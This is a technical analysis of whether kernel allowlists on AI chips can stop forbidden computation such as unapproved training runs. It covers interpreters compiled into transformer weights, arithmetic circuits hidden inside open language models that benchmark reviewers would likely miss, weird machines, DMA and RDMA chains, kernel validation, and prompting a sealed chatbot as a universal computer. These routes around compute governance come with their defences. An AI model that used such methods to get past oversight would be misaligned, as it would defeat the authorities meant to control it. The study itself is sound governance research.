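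The model takes the program as text and writes a record of the program's execution, using at most five tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) for each instruction. It can't change anything it has already written, so it finds the current value of a memory cell by looking back for the most recent entry about that cell.

The lookup relies on a small piece of algebra. The entry for cell j gets the two-number key (2j, −j²), and a search for cell i uses the query (i, 1). The score is

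2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is largest when j = i. The next-best cell scores exactly 1 less, so if the weights multiply all the scores by 10 before the softmax, a neighbouring cell gets about 0.005% of the weight of the right one. Because the keys are points in a plane, the software can also find the best match with a geometric shortcut, without comparing the query with every earlier entry. The time per lookup then grows with the logarithm of the record's length.

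Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on a CPU, and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. At that rate a million tokens take about half a minute, so the claim in his summary of millions of steps in seconds is somewhat overstated. The speed comes from the shortcut, which an ordinary attention kernel doesn't use. On a GPU whose allowlist contains only standard kernels, the same weights should still run programs, but each step would take longer as the record grew.

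The article came without code. The most detailed independent check is *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a blog post by @austegard.com, a software architect who had an AI agent rebuild the design from the article alone. In a day and a half, the agent produced a transformer with 12 instructions and 964 parameters. It ran programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication by repeated addition and a few other tasks, and its record matched a conventional interpreter's token for token on every test. The lookup shortcut also worked, and was 35 times faster than a full scan at 50,000 entries.

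The rebuild confirms the mechanism but not the headline speed, and it used a toy instruction set instead of WebAssembly. Instead of calculating the weights, the agent also tried to learn them by training a transformer to execute programs. The trained model learned to fetch the right numbers but added them unreliably, and at its best it got 39 of 50 test runs completely right.

Percepta now has a public repository, transformer-vm, for compiling programs into transformer weights. Another developer has published *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, a model that also executes WebAssembly with weights that a compiler calculated.

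### Programs inside ordinary language models

An inspector might recognise Loom or Percepta's transformer by its unusual weights. In Loom, 99.9% of the weights are zero, and the rest take only 27 different values. But a developer can also add a program to a working language model without changing the rest of it.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added an arithmetic circuit to two small open models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, which make many mistakes on long sums without it. He widened the models' internal vectors and filled the new space with weights, calculated without training, that add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits. In Granite, the circuit has 1.33 million nonzero weights, about 0.036% of the model's total.

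Granite got the whole number right on 97% of 1,200 arithmetic problems, up from 16%, and Qwen on 99.5%, up from 47%. Their other abilities hardly changed. Granite's score on a standard set of school maths problems went from 73.2% to 74.2%, and its score on a set of science questions stayed at about 75%. The circuits also stayed inactive on all 11,134 inputs that Sah chose to lie outside their range. Sah is an independent researcher and these are his own measurements, but they suggest that a reviewer running benchmarks on the modified Granite would be unlikely to discover the circuit unless the tests included long sums.

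Model weights can hide more than arithmetic. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two projects, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that compiled a processor into Qwen 3.5 4B, and a third, qwenGPU, that put a processor with several parallel lanes into the 2B version. LM2 embeds the calculations of one trained network in the weights of another, so running the outer model also runs the inner one.

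Researchers build these systems for ordinary reasons. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) is a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights, for studying what transformers can represent. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) uses a small frozen language model as an interpreter. A larger model compiles a task into a small file of additional weights, which the frozen model runs as its program. With 0.6 billion parameters, the interpreter matched a prompted 32-billion-parameter model on the project's own benchmark, using about a fiftieth of the memory. Developers change programs by swapping the weight files.

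All these systems run the same few operations, mostly matrix multiplication, softmax and simple functions of single numbers. An authority that approves kernels for those operations cannot tell from the hashes whether the operator has loaded a chatbot, a Sudoku solver or a simulated processor. Approving the weights along with the kernels would exclude the operator's own weights, but it would not help if the approved weights implemented an interpreter, because the operator could then supply the program as input.

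### Virtual machines on GPUs

An interpreter written as a new kernel can be much faster than one made of neural-network layers. *Towards a Linear-Algebraic Hypervisor* (Considine, 2026) describes a virtual machine for Nvidia GPUs, which is software that imitates a simple computer. It has seven instructions: load, add, multiply, store, jump if not zero, read an input and print an output. Any other instruction code halts the machine. Each virtual machine keeps its program and data in the same small memory, and the GPU runs a great many of these machines at once.

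GPUs are poorly suited to this kind of work because they execute threads in groups that share each instruction. If the machines in one group have reached different instructions, the group must handle each case in turn. Considine mostly avoids this delay by writing the kernel without branches, using the same principle as the selection formula.

Considine tested the design on 8 million randomly generated programs, each running for up to a million steps. It ran up to 147 times as fast as serial evaluation on a conventional processor, but this figure doesn't compare interpreted programs with kernels written for the same task. Each machine has only about 250 memory cells of 32 bits, because he keeps its whole memory in the GPU's fast registers and CUDA allows at most 255 of them per thread. Larger memories are possible but slower.

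VectorVisor, an earlier system that Considine cites, runs WebAssembly programs on GPUs by binary translation. It turns each program into new GPU code with a new hash, so a device that enforces an allowlist would refuse to load it. Considine's interpreter runs every program with the same unchanged kernel. If an authority approved that kernel, the operator could run any program that fits in a machine's memory without asking again.

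Careful reviewers would keep an explicit interpreter like that kernel off the allowlist, because its purpose is plain from its source code. The lookup and write kernels are harder to refuse, because each has an innocent use and they form an interpreter only when combined.

### Approved interpreters on ordinary computers

Program allowlists on office computers have had the same problem for years. App Control for Business, a Windows feature, blocks programs an administrator hasn't approved, but many approved programs are interpreters, which read scripts from files and run them. An attacker who can't start their own program may still be able to run a script through an interpreter that Microsoft has signed.

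Microsoft's documentation describes two main responses. The first is a list of applications that can get around an allowlist, and Microsoft recommends blocking them unless an organisation needs them. Many are Microsoft's own tools, including debuggers and interactive versions of the C# and F# languages. One entry, the build tool msbuild.exe, can compile and run code in a project file. Microsoft advises blocking it except on the computers of developers who use it for their work.

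The second response is for interpreters that are too useful to block, above all PowerShell, the scripting language that administrators use to manage Windows. When an App Control policy is in force, PowerShell checks each script against it. Approved scripts run with full powers, while the rest run in Constrained Language Mode, where they can't call Windows functions directly or use most of the .NET software library. This works only because Microsoft changed PowerShell to consult the policy, and an interpreter that doesn't consult it will run any script it is given.

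Blocking the kernels that multiply matrices or look things up in tables would make an AI chip useless for AI. Constrained Language Mode wouldn't work either, because it limits what a script can touch, such as system functions and other programs, but allows loops, variables and arithmetic. An unapproved script can still calculate anything, given enough time. That is acceptable on an office computer, where the danger is damage to the system or theft of its data, but an authority trying to prevent a training run is concerned with the calculation itself. It would have to copy the other half of Microsoft's arrangement and check each script before it runs. On a GPU, that means checking the weights and tables in the buffers, which serve as the scripts.

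## Unintended computation and weird machines

The kernels in every example so far did exactly what reviewers would expect, but kernels can also have faults. If some input makes a kernel write outside its output buffer, for instance, the operator may be able to do things that no sequence of correct launches would allow. Security researchers call a computer that arises from such faults a weird machine.

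### Dullien's definition

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, introduced the term "weird machine" in a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* He was describing how skilled attackers find a machine hidden inside their target and program it with crafted input. Bratus and several colleagues developed the idea in a 2011 article, and other researchers adopted the term with varying meanings. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* formally defined it in 2017.

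Dullien starts from the program that the developer meant to write. He treats it as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states plus rules that determine the next state for each input. The developer then writes code that imitates this intended machine on a general-purpose processor. The processor has far more possible states than the intended machine, and Dullien divides them into three groups:

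- Sane states each represent a state of the intended machine.
- Transitory states occur partway through an intended step and always lead to its proper end, whatever input arrives.
- Weird states are all the rest.

A processor can enter a weird state because of a programming error, a hardware fault that flips a bit, or a mistake in copying the program. The code usually can't detect this, so it keeps applying steps written for sane states. Each new input triggers one of those steps, so the inputs act as instructions and whoever sends them is programming the machine. Dullien's weird machine is the computing device that results when the intended machine's steps operate on weird states. An exploit is a program for this device that breaks one of the intended machine's security properties.

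A weird machine's instruction set depends on the code and on the weird state where the attacker starts. Nobody designed it, and the attacker has to work out what each instruction does. Dullien thinks this is one reason even experts often misjudge whether an attacker can exploit an error.

### What one flipped bit can do

Dullien illustrates the definition with a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. The security property is that nobody can obtain someone else's secret more easily than by guessing among about 4 billion possible passwords.

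He writes two versions of the server. The first keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from start to finish. The second uses linked lists, in which each record holds a password, a secret and the address of the next record. He then lets an attacker flip one bit of the server's memory at any moment.

In the linked-list version, the attacker uses the flip to change one of these addresses so that the server reads the next record one cell out of step. The server now mistakes a secret the attacker stored earlier for a password, so the attacker sends that secret as a password. The server finds a match and deletes the misread record, which overwrites the victim's password in the neighbouring cell with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the victim's secret. Apart from the flip, the attacker has sent only ordinary requests, and the server's code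 has never jumped anywhere it shouldn't.

The array version is secure against the same attacker. Dullien proves that anything an attacker could learn with the flip, it could also learn without it by sending at most 10,000 extra requests, which barely improves its odds of guessing a password among 4 billion possibilities. Both servers implement the same intended machine and differ only in how they lay out data in memory.

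A reviewer who checks what a kernel is meant to compute could therefore still miss a weird machine in how it handles memory. Common AI kernels are less prone to this because most of them step through plain arrays in a regular pattern.

### The lookup kernel with a bad index

Unrolled programs and interpreters don't need weird states, so the adder and the Turing machine would still work if every bug in every kernel were fixed. To distinguish them from weird machines, an authority needs a specification of what each kernel does for each permitted input. Anything within the specification is composition, even if the result is surprising.

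*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) defines a weird machine without relying on what the developer intended. The weird machine is everything an attacker can make the compiled version of a program do that the source program could never be made to do under the rules of its language. In one example, a program asks for a user's number and returns that user's database record. The source program accepts only a whole number, but the compiled version inserts the input into a text command for the database, so an attacker who enters "0 OR true" receives the whole table.

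A lookup kernel shows where the two accounts differ. Suppose its table has ten rows and the host asks for row 50. If the specification calls for zeros or an error message, a kernel that returns them is behaving as intended. Often the specification doesn't cover this case. In C, reading past the end of an array is undefined behaviour, which means the language guarantees nothing about the result. Paykin and colleagues note that compilers almost always produce code that silently reads whatever is at that position in memory.

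Under Dullien's definition, the kernel has then entered a weird state. Under the test from Paykin and colleagues, whether the read counts as an exploit depends on what it reveals. If it reveals the operator's own data, it is not an exploit, because the operator could have fetched the same numbers legitimately by giving the kernel a different table address. If the data belongs to someone else, the read is an exploit, because no legitimate launch could have produced that data.

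The second test suits an allowlist better, because the operator owns most of what is in the chip's memory and gains little from reading it in an odd way. The danger is in the few things the authority withholds from the operator, such as the code of a kernel that has already passed the hash check. An operator who could overwrite that code could run anything at full speed, which would make the allowlist useless. Security researchers have already exploited memory errors in GPU kernels.

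### Minsky's universal machine

*Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?* (Johnson, 2021) reports an arbitrary code execution vulnerability in a universal Turing machine that Marvin Minsky published in 1967. Such a vulnerability lets someone who should only supply data run their own program.

Minsky's universal machine stores the tape of the machine it is imitating and that machine's rules in separate stretches of a single tape. Johnson treats the rules as the program and the imitated tape as input from an untrusted user. The input should consist of 0s and 1s, which the universal machine temporarily changes into As and Bs to mark its place. Johnson's crafted input already contains As and Bs, along with the symbols that separate one rule from the next. This sends the head too far left, into the user's data. By the end of the second cycle, the machine is working entirely from rules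 that the user wrote.

The machine accepts these symbols because Minsky left many of its transitions implicit to keep his diagram readable. The shorthand creates about 70 transitions that the machine doesn't need, and the attack uses nearly 30 of them. Johnson suggests removing the unneeded transitions, or checking beforehand that the input contains only 0s and 1s. He says the vulnerability has no practical consequences, since nobody relies on Minsky's machine for security.

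The attack is hard to classify because a universal machine can already run any program by design, so the attack changes only who chooses the program. Whether this counts as a weird machine depends on whether the specification separates trusted rules from untrusted input. A plain kernel allowlist doesn't separate them, since the operator supplies both the rules and the tape and so has no boundary to break.

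The boundary appears once an authority approves data as well as kernels. Suppose the authority has approved the rule table of the six-launch Turing machine by its hash, so the operator supplies only the tape. Suppose also that the lookup kernel doesn't check its index, and that the operator can choose what lies next to each buffer in memory. If the operator writes a 2 on the tape, where only 0 and 1 are valid, the lookup that should pick one of the current state's two rules instead reads the three numbers stored after them. If the operator has put 0, 2 and 3 there, the machine writes a 0, stays where it is and goes to state 3.

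The approved table has only states 0 to 2, so on the next step the lookup for state 3 reads past the end of the table, where the operator has stored more rules. From then on, the machine runs the operator's program, although the approved table hasn't changed. Either a bounds check in the kernel or Johnson's check on the input would prevent this. An authority that approves model weights or other tables along with its kernels therefore has to worry about memory errors that would be harmless under a plain kernel allowlist.

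### Computing without instructions

Some hardware can compute without running a program in the usual sense. *The Page-Fault Weird Machine* (Bangert, Bratus and colleagues, 2013) describes a general-purpose computer built from the error handling in Intel's 32-bit processors.

When a program uses an invalid memory address, the processor raises a page fault. It saves its current state to memory, loads another state from a table, and tries to start a handler, the code that deals with the fault. Bangert and colleagues gave the handler an invalid address too, so trying to start it causes another fault, and the cycle repeats. No instruction ever completes, but on each fault the processor loads a number from one memory cell, reduces it by one unit as it stores an error code, and saves the result to another cell. If the number is already zero, the processor can't store the error code and raises a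 double fault, which has a different next step in the tables.

Each fault therefore copies a number, subtracts from it, and branches if it was zero. Like SUBLEQ, this one operation is enough to build any program. Bangert and colleagues used it to run the Game of Life, a well-known grid simulation, at 31 operations per cell. The construction has little direct use for an attacker, because it requires control of the processor's memory tables and their compiler could handle only a few thousand operations. It matters to anyone who judges a system by the instructions it executes, because a complete list of those instructions would show none of this computation.

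All the tables have valid entries, and the construction uses only documented features of the processor. It is hard to call this a weird machine under Dullien's definition, because the processor never departs from its specification. Bangert and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any programming model someone can build from the operations a system exposes. The broader meaning is more useful for finding gaps in an allowlist, which relies on all computation on the accelerator taking place in kernels.

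### Copy engines and network cards

Direct memory access (DMA) engines are circuits that copy data so that the CPU doesn't have to. *Run-DMA* (Rushanan and Checkoway, 2015) showed that chains of DMA copies on commodity hardware can carry out arbitrary computation.

Copying can be used for computation because a copy command is itself a few numbers in memory, such as a source address, a destination address and a length. If one copy can overwrite the source address in the next command, the next copy becomes a table lookup. Overwriting the destination address instead turns the next copy into a write to a calculated position. The six-launch Turing machine is built from these two operations.

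Network cards can also perform unintended computation. Many data centres use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read and write another's memory without involving the second server's CPU. The host queues commands for the card to carry out. In *RDMA is Turing complete, we just did not know it yet!*, Reda, Canini and colleagues (2021) used these commands to run programs on unmodified Mellanox ConnectX cards, a product line now owned by Nvidia.

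The standard commands have no "if", but they include compare-and-swap, which replaces the value in a memory cell if it matches an expected value. Reda and colleagues aim compare-and-swap at another command that is still waiting in the queue and initially does nothing. If two values match, compare-and-swap turns the waiting command into a write. Otherwise, the command still does nothing. Two other existing commands keep the card from fetching the waiting command before the change has taken effect. To create loops, they make the card go round the queue again, which is possible because the queue is a ring and the card doesn't erase commands after executing them.

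Reda and colleagues were trying to speed up databases, not to attack anything. Their card could look up a record in another server's memory up to 2.6 times faster than the best existing RDMA methods, and it kept working when the server's operating system crashed. One port of a ConnectX-5 card could execute about 700,000 "if" operations per second, compared with 63 million plain writes. Loops that ran without help from the CPU managed about 300,000 passes per second. These rates are far too low for the arithmetic in a training run, but deciding which data goes where next doesn't require much speed.

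Copy and network commands aren't kernels, so a kernel allowlist doesn't cover them. An authority might keep lookup kernels off its list to try to limit what the other kernels can build, but the operator could still perform lookups using copies. The host can do this without special hardware by reading a number from GPU memory and then issuing a copy from the corresponding address. A chain that runs on a copy engine or network card would give the operator the same advantages as a conditional node.

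None of these three results concerns a GPU's own copy engines. An operator could chain those the same way only if a copy can write to the memory where later commands are waiting. The designer of a governance device could prevent this by keeping the commands in memory that copies can't write to. The network card deserves particular care because Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor there. If that processor inspects only the data passing through the card, the operator could still have the card execute commands that rewrite each other.

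### Validating kernels before they run

The main published defence against faulty kernels is to prove, before a kernel runs, that it can't misuse memory. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this on an AMD graphics card so that applications that don't trust one another can share a GPU safely. Its validator analyses each kernel's compiled machine code when an application loads it, so the system's security doesn't depend on the compiler. Separate monitoring software means that it doesn't depend on the GPU's driver either.

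The validator proves that the kernel never reads leftover data from a hardware register, that it accesses memory only where it has permission for that kind of access, and that it starts at its official entry point and jumps only to valid places in its own code. The proof covers every possible run of the kernel, and it remains valid after the check because Honeycomb keeps the code in memory that applications can't modify.

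Mai and colleagues illustrate the method with a kernel that fills an array with one value. It runs as up to 128 blocks of 256 threads, and thread t of block g writes four bytes at the address

base + 4·(256·g + t).

The largest possible value of 256·g + t is 256·127 + 255 = 32,767, so the last write starts 131,068 bytes after the base address and ends 131,072 bytes after it. If the permitted region extends at least that far beyond the base, no thread can write outside it. The host supplies the base address only at launch, so the validator attaches a precondition to the proof, and a separate trusted component checks the actual arguments against it at every launch.

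This works well for kernels whose addresses follow a simple formula, including matrix multiplication, but not for lookups, where the address depends on a number read from memory. For those, Honeycomb requires the developer to add a runtime check to the kernel. The kernels for running BERT, a language model, needed no such checks. Those for NanoGPT, a program that trains small language models, needed 44, mostly because training sorts some of its data.

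Honeycomb's overhead was low. BERT ran 2% slower than on AMD's standard software, and NanoGPT showed no slowdown. Across all 23 test programs, running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer, partly because Honeycomb uses a different driver. Validating all of NanoGPT's kernels was a one-time step that took 162 milliseconds. Checking the arguments of a matrix multiplication took about 0.04 microseconds per launch. Inspecting the whole launch request took about 8 microseconds, which is noticeable only in programs made up of many small, fast kernels.

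Honeycomb also restricts copying. Applications can't create their own DMA queues, and all data moving between the host and the GPU passes through one trusted kernel. This slowed a few programs considerably, including one that made 108,000 tiny transfers and ran 42% slower. Much of the overhead for large transfers comes from encrypting the data, and an authority that only wanted to control which copies take place might not need encryption.

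An authority could use the same method for an allowlist. It would validate each kernel once before signing it, and the device would only have to check the preconditions at launch. That would remove most of the weird machines that arise from memory errors in kernels, though not those that start with a hardware fault. The method wouldn't necessarily stop the attack on the approved rule table, because the proof concerns whole regions of memory. If the table and the operator's extra rules both lie in regions that the kernel may read, a lookup that runs from one into the other passes the check. The authority would need limits for each buffer to prevent this.

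Even if validation enforced limits for each buffer, it would not affect unrolled programs or interpreters. Every launch in the adder reads and writes only its own buffers, as does every launch in the Turing machine when the tape and rules are well formed, and a bounds check in the lookup kernel would never trigger. In a larger example from Honeycomb's own tests, the kernels for running a finished BERT model and for training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with NanoGPT all passed validation. An authority that wanted to allow the first workload and forbid the second could not tell them apart by proving that their kernels use memory correctly.

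## Whether any useful allowlist falls short of general computation

An authority can also try to limit the operator by approving a list of kernels that is too weak for forbidden programs but still strong enough to be useful. Whether the kernels on a list can be combined into forbidden programs depends mostly on four conditions, and almost any list that an AI developer would accept meets all of them.

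### The argument

Suppose that:

1. The list contains a kernel that multiplies two arrays supplied by the operator, or kernels that apply a linear map and a nonlinear function such as ReLU.
2. The output of one launch can become an input of a later launch.
3. The operator chooses the data.
4. The operator chooses the order and number of launches.

The operator can then compute every Boolean function of finitely many bits on the accelerator, because multiplication gives NAND as 1 − ab for bits a and b, and chaining NANDs is enough to build any such function.

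With unlimited launches and storage, the operator can also carry out every algorithm. One step of a Turing machine with a tape of N cells turns a finite string of bits (the tape, the head's position and the state) into another. That step is a finite Boolean function, so some fixed series of launches computes it. The host CPU repeats that series, switches to one for a longer tape when the head nears the end, and stops when the machine halts. The CPU only counts, checks a few bits and reserves memory, so the generality comes from the kernels.

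The nonlinear function doesn't have to be ReLU. For any function g, any numbers x, u and v, and bits a and b,

g(x + ua + vb) = g(x) + a·[g(x + u) − g(x)] + b·[g(x + v) − g(x)] + ab·D,

where D = g(x + u + v) − g(x + u) − g(x + v) + g(x). If g is continuous and its graph is not a straight line, some choice of x, u and v makes D nonzero. The operator can then subtract the other terms and divide by D, which leaves ab. With squaring, for example, x = 0 and u = v = 1 give D = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. An authority therefore can't escape the argument by approving an unusual activation function.

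The four conditions are sufficient for general computation but not necessary. The six launches that ran the busy beaver form a universal machine without arithmetic, even if an authority fixes their order and the operator chooses only the data and the number of repetitions.

### Lists with only linear kernels

A list that contains only addition does fall short, at least in exact arithmetic. Every result is a sum of the inputs, each counted a whole number of times, plus a constant. Any function f of that form satisfies

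f(1, 1) + f(0, 0) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1).

For AND, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so no series of additions can compute it.

Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, fail in the same way. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs with fixed weights, so the equation still holds after any number of transforms. It also holds for every other linear map with fixed constants. A user limited to an allowlist of these maps could still sharpen an image, remove hum from a recording or calculate how heat spreads through a uniform material, by transforming a signal, scaling each frequency by a fixed amount and transforming back.

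But users would soon want more. Many would ask for a kernel that calculates the power spectrum, which shows how strong each frequency is by squaring its magnitude. For bits, (a + b)² = a + b + 2ab, so

ab = ((a + b)² − a − b) / 2.

The Fourier transform of two numbers returns their sum and their difference, and the inverse transform returns half of each. Together with the power spectrum, these provide every step of the formula, and one more subtraction gives 1 − ab. Users who want to supply their own filters would need a kernel that multiplies two arrays of their choosing, and adding that kernel immediately makes the list universal.

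Rounding can also break the limit. Just above 16,777,216, the 32-bit floating-point format can represent only even numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216 under the usual rule, while 16,777,216 + 2 is exact. If the operator adds two bits a and b, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it again in separate launches, the result is 2 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is twice their AND. An allowlist of only Fourier transforms and their inverses could therefore be universal too, if its kernels transform pairs of numbers with ordinary 32-bit additions and subtractions.

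Integer addition doesn't round. If a sum is too large, it wraps around to the start of the range, and the equation still holds apart from multiples of the range. But the operator may be able to copy part of a number. In 16-bit arithmetic, 128a + 128b equals 256 when both bits are 1, and the chip stores 256 as an upper byte of 1 and a lower byte of 0. Copying only the upper byte gives a AND b. To keep a linear list from becoming universal, the authority would therefore need integer kernels, fixed constants, and a device that blocks copying or reading part of a number.

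Even then, the host could read the sums, apply ReLU on the CPU and write the results back. The accelerator would do only linear arithmetic, but the combined system would be universal. The drawback is that the operator must move every intermediate value between the host and the accelerator.

### Models with sealed weights

An authority could instead approve a model's weights by hash along with the kernels, so that the operator can't change them. This removes much of the operator's choice of data, but whether it prevents general computation depends on how much of the model the operator has to run at once.

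Suppose the operator can launch a single layer and choose its inputs. Each neuron in the layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and applies ReLU. Suppose one neuron has the weights −1.5, −2 and 0.5 for three of its inputs. The operator puts bits a and b in the first two, the number 2 in the third, and zeros everywhere else. The neuron returns

ReLU(1 − 1.5a − 2b),

which is 1 if both bits are 0 and 0 otherwise. This is NOR ("not or"), which is functionally complete on its own, like NAND. The operator copies the result into an input cell for the next gate and launches the layer again.

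The same method works with less convenient weights. If they are small, the operator can copy the same bit into several inputs with negative weights until those weights add up to −1 or less. The constant input can also cancel the neuron's bias. In a large trained layer, a neuron typically has thousands of positive and negative weights, so a suitable neuron is probably easy to find. Sealing the weights layer by layer would therefore stop the operator from loading another model in the normal way, but not from computing arbitrary functions.

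The case is different if the authority approves a whole model as one unit and the operator sees only the final output. One pass performs a fixed number of operations on an input of limited size, and the operator can't reach the layers inside. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier proof that a transformer that doesn't feed its output back can't even compute parity, which is whether a string of any length contains an odd number of ones.

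The host can still connect one pass to the next. For example, an operator might be able to use a sealed image classifier as a NAND gate. Each input picture has two halves, with bit a determining the left half and bit b the right. The operator searches for two left halves and two right halves such that the classifier labels the picture "dog" when both bits are 1 and "cat" for the other three combinations. The host uses the label to choose half of the next picture, and so on through a circuit. The search might fail for some classifiers, and each gate would take a full run of the network, perhaps billions of operations. An operator who can read a chip's outputs and choose its inputs can always feed the outputs back in. An authority can make this slow, but preventing it would mean withholding the outputs.

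### Prompting a fixed language model

Language models normally feed their output back as input, using their own earlier tokens to produce the next one. A published theorem seems to settle whether an allowlist that supports this falls short of general computation.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, which can be any length. They start with a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions halt the machine, move a head left or right, write a 0 or a 1, or jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a particular bit. The prompt lists the machine's program in an alphabet of 23 tokens. The transformer records each step it carries out and works out the current state of the tapes from that record. A computation that takes an ordinary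 Turing machine t steps takes the transformer at most on the order of t log t tokens.

Qiu and colleagues prove the theorem for weights they construct by hand, and they replace softmax with a version of attention that ignores everything except the best match. They assume exact arithmetic, and their analysis requires more digits as the input and the record grow. The model must also be able to read the whole record, however long it becomes. A deployed model has fixed numerical precision and a fixed context window, which limits how much text it can read at once.

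Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most proofs of this kind describe a family of models, with a larger window or finer precision for longer inputs. They compare this to Boolean circuits, where each circuit handles inputs of one length and no single circuit is universal. For a fixed model, they show that the result depends on how the surrounding software handles text that no longer fits in the window:

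- If the software replaces old text with a summary that the model writes, the system has a constant amount of memory. It can't check the addition of binary numbers of arbitrary length.
- If the model reads from the front of a string while the software adds one token at the back and removes one from the front, the system is as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input.
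- If the model can read and write an external memory, the system can be Turing-complete.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) gives a similar result, with the context window serving as the memory. Transformers with fixed precision and a window of length s can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in memory proportional to s, as long as s is at least the input length.

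*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length. Rounding makes the numbers that mark each token's position repeat, and very small attention weights become zero. Even with exact arithmetic, the effect of changing one token on the model's scores shrinks towards zero as the text grows. The paper also proves that an agent made of finite-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools can carry out any algorithm.

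These negative results offer little protection for a chip under an allowlist, because the software that manages the context runs on the host and the operator can choose the most powerful version. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) does this with an existing model, Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct. The paper uses a Lag system, an old model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, adds the result of the matching rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. This Lag system has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, and it can simulate a universal Turing machine. Fourteen of the rules add two symbols, which allows the string to grow, and the rest add one.

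Automated trial and error produced one system prompt that made the model apply all 1,857 rules correctly. The model always chose its most likely token, so the same pair of symbols always gave the same answer. Testing every rule therefore proves that the model applies them all correctly, as long as it keeps running in the same way. The context window stays short, while the string outside it can grow without limit. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) had reported the same result for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 with a system of 2,027 rules.

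An authority that approves a sealed chatbot thus approves a universal computer, though one that needs a full model call for every symbol or two. Training the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests would probably not help, since each request is only for the symbol that follows a pair of other symbols. The ability does not come from training, since Lewandowski and colleagues obtained the same result from untrained networks with random weights, after training a separate translator to turn the Lag system's symbols into suitable inputs and to read the outputs.

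### Finite memory

Strictly speaking, no real chip is Turing-complete. A chip with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so a program that runs longer than 2^M steps must repeat a state. If nothing outside intervenes, it then loops forever. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, or 640 billion bits, so its limit is 2^(640 billion) steps.

Finite memory also limits chips without an allowlist, and nobody considers those chips safe for that reason. The computations an allowlist is meant to forbid are finite too. For example, a training run of fixed length is one very large Boolean function, so functionally complete kernels can compute it, with the host storing whatever doesn't fit on the chip.

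In theory, a reviewer can determine whether any program with finite memory halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state. But a program with only 64 bits of memory can pass through about 18 billion billion states, which would take about 585 years at a billion steps per second.

Memory limits would help more if the device, rather than the host, kept the text of a conversation with a sealed model. A window of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 holds 1.7 million bits, or about 210 kilobytes. If the model had no other memory and always chose its most likely token, no conversation could carry out a calculation that needs more working memory than that. Training a modern neural network takes far more. The operator could get around this limit by saving pieces of the text and pasting them into new conversations, so the device would also have to limit what each conversation brings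 in.

### Whether a reviewer could recognise a forbidden program

An authority might accept that the approved kernels can compute anything and plan to inspect each program before it runs. Inspection raises the question of decidability, which is whether an algorithm can always determine what a given program does. This is separate from the question of which computations the kernels can perform (expressiveness).

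Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program trains a language model. For any program P that trains nothing itself, we can write a second program that runs P and then trains a language model. The second program trains a model if and only if P halts, so we could use the checker to decide whether P halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

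The theorem still allows a checker that is right about many programs and rejects any it can't settle, as Honeycomb's validator does when it refuses to run a lookup kernel without a runtime check. A checker can also decide questions about a program's text, such as whether it uses a particular kernel. The theorem doesn't apply to unrolled programs, which always finish and take inputs of a fixed size. A reviewer could in principle try every input to such a program, but 300 input bits allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every circuit, even to tell whether its output is ever 1.

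Petrie and Aarne mention Rice's theorem as a limit on analysing workloads in advance, but say it's unclear how much it matters for accelerators. They point out that the problem disappears if the device builds the compute graph as the workload runs. The graph then records the operations that happened, so it doesn't need to represent branches the program might have taken.

Checking a log of the run removes the undecidability, since any finished run is a finite list of operations. But the log also has to identify the data, by its contents or by hashes that the operator must later explain, because the six-launch Turing machine can otherwise produce identical logs for different programs. The device also can't record an operation before it happens, so a check of the log can stop the rest of a forbidden run but not the part already done.

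### Permissions that combine

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a similar problem in computer security in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described a computer's permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might access, and each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". Users can change the table only through a fixed list of commands, such as one that lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. Harrison and colleagues asked whether some sequence of these commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it.

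This closely resembles a kernel allowlist, with the table as memory and the commands as approved kernels. An administrator can approve each command for a good reason and still not know what a long series of them will allow. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a given right can leak. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005), a set of lecture slides, outlines the proof, which emulates a Turing machine with the permission system. Rights in the table represent the tape's symbols, and each rule of the machine becomes a command. The system leaks the given right only if the machine reaches a particular state, so predicting leaks would solve the halting problem.

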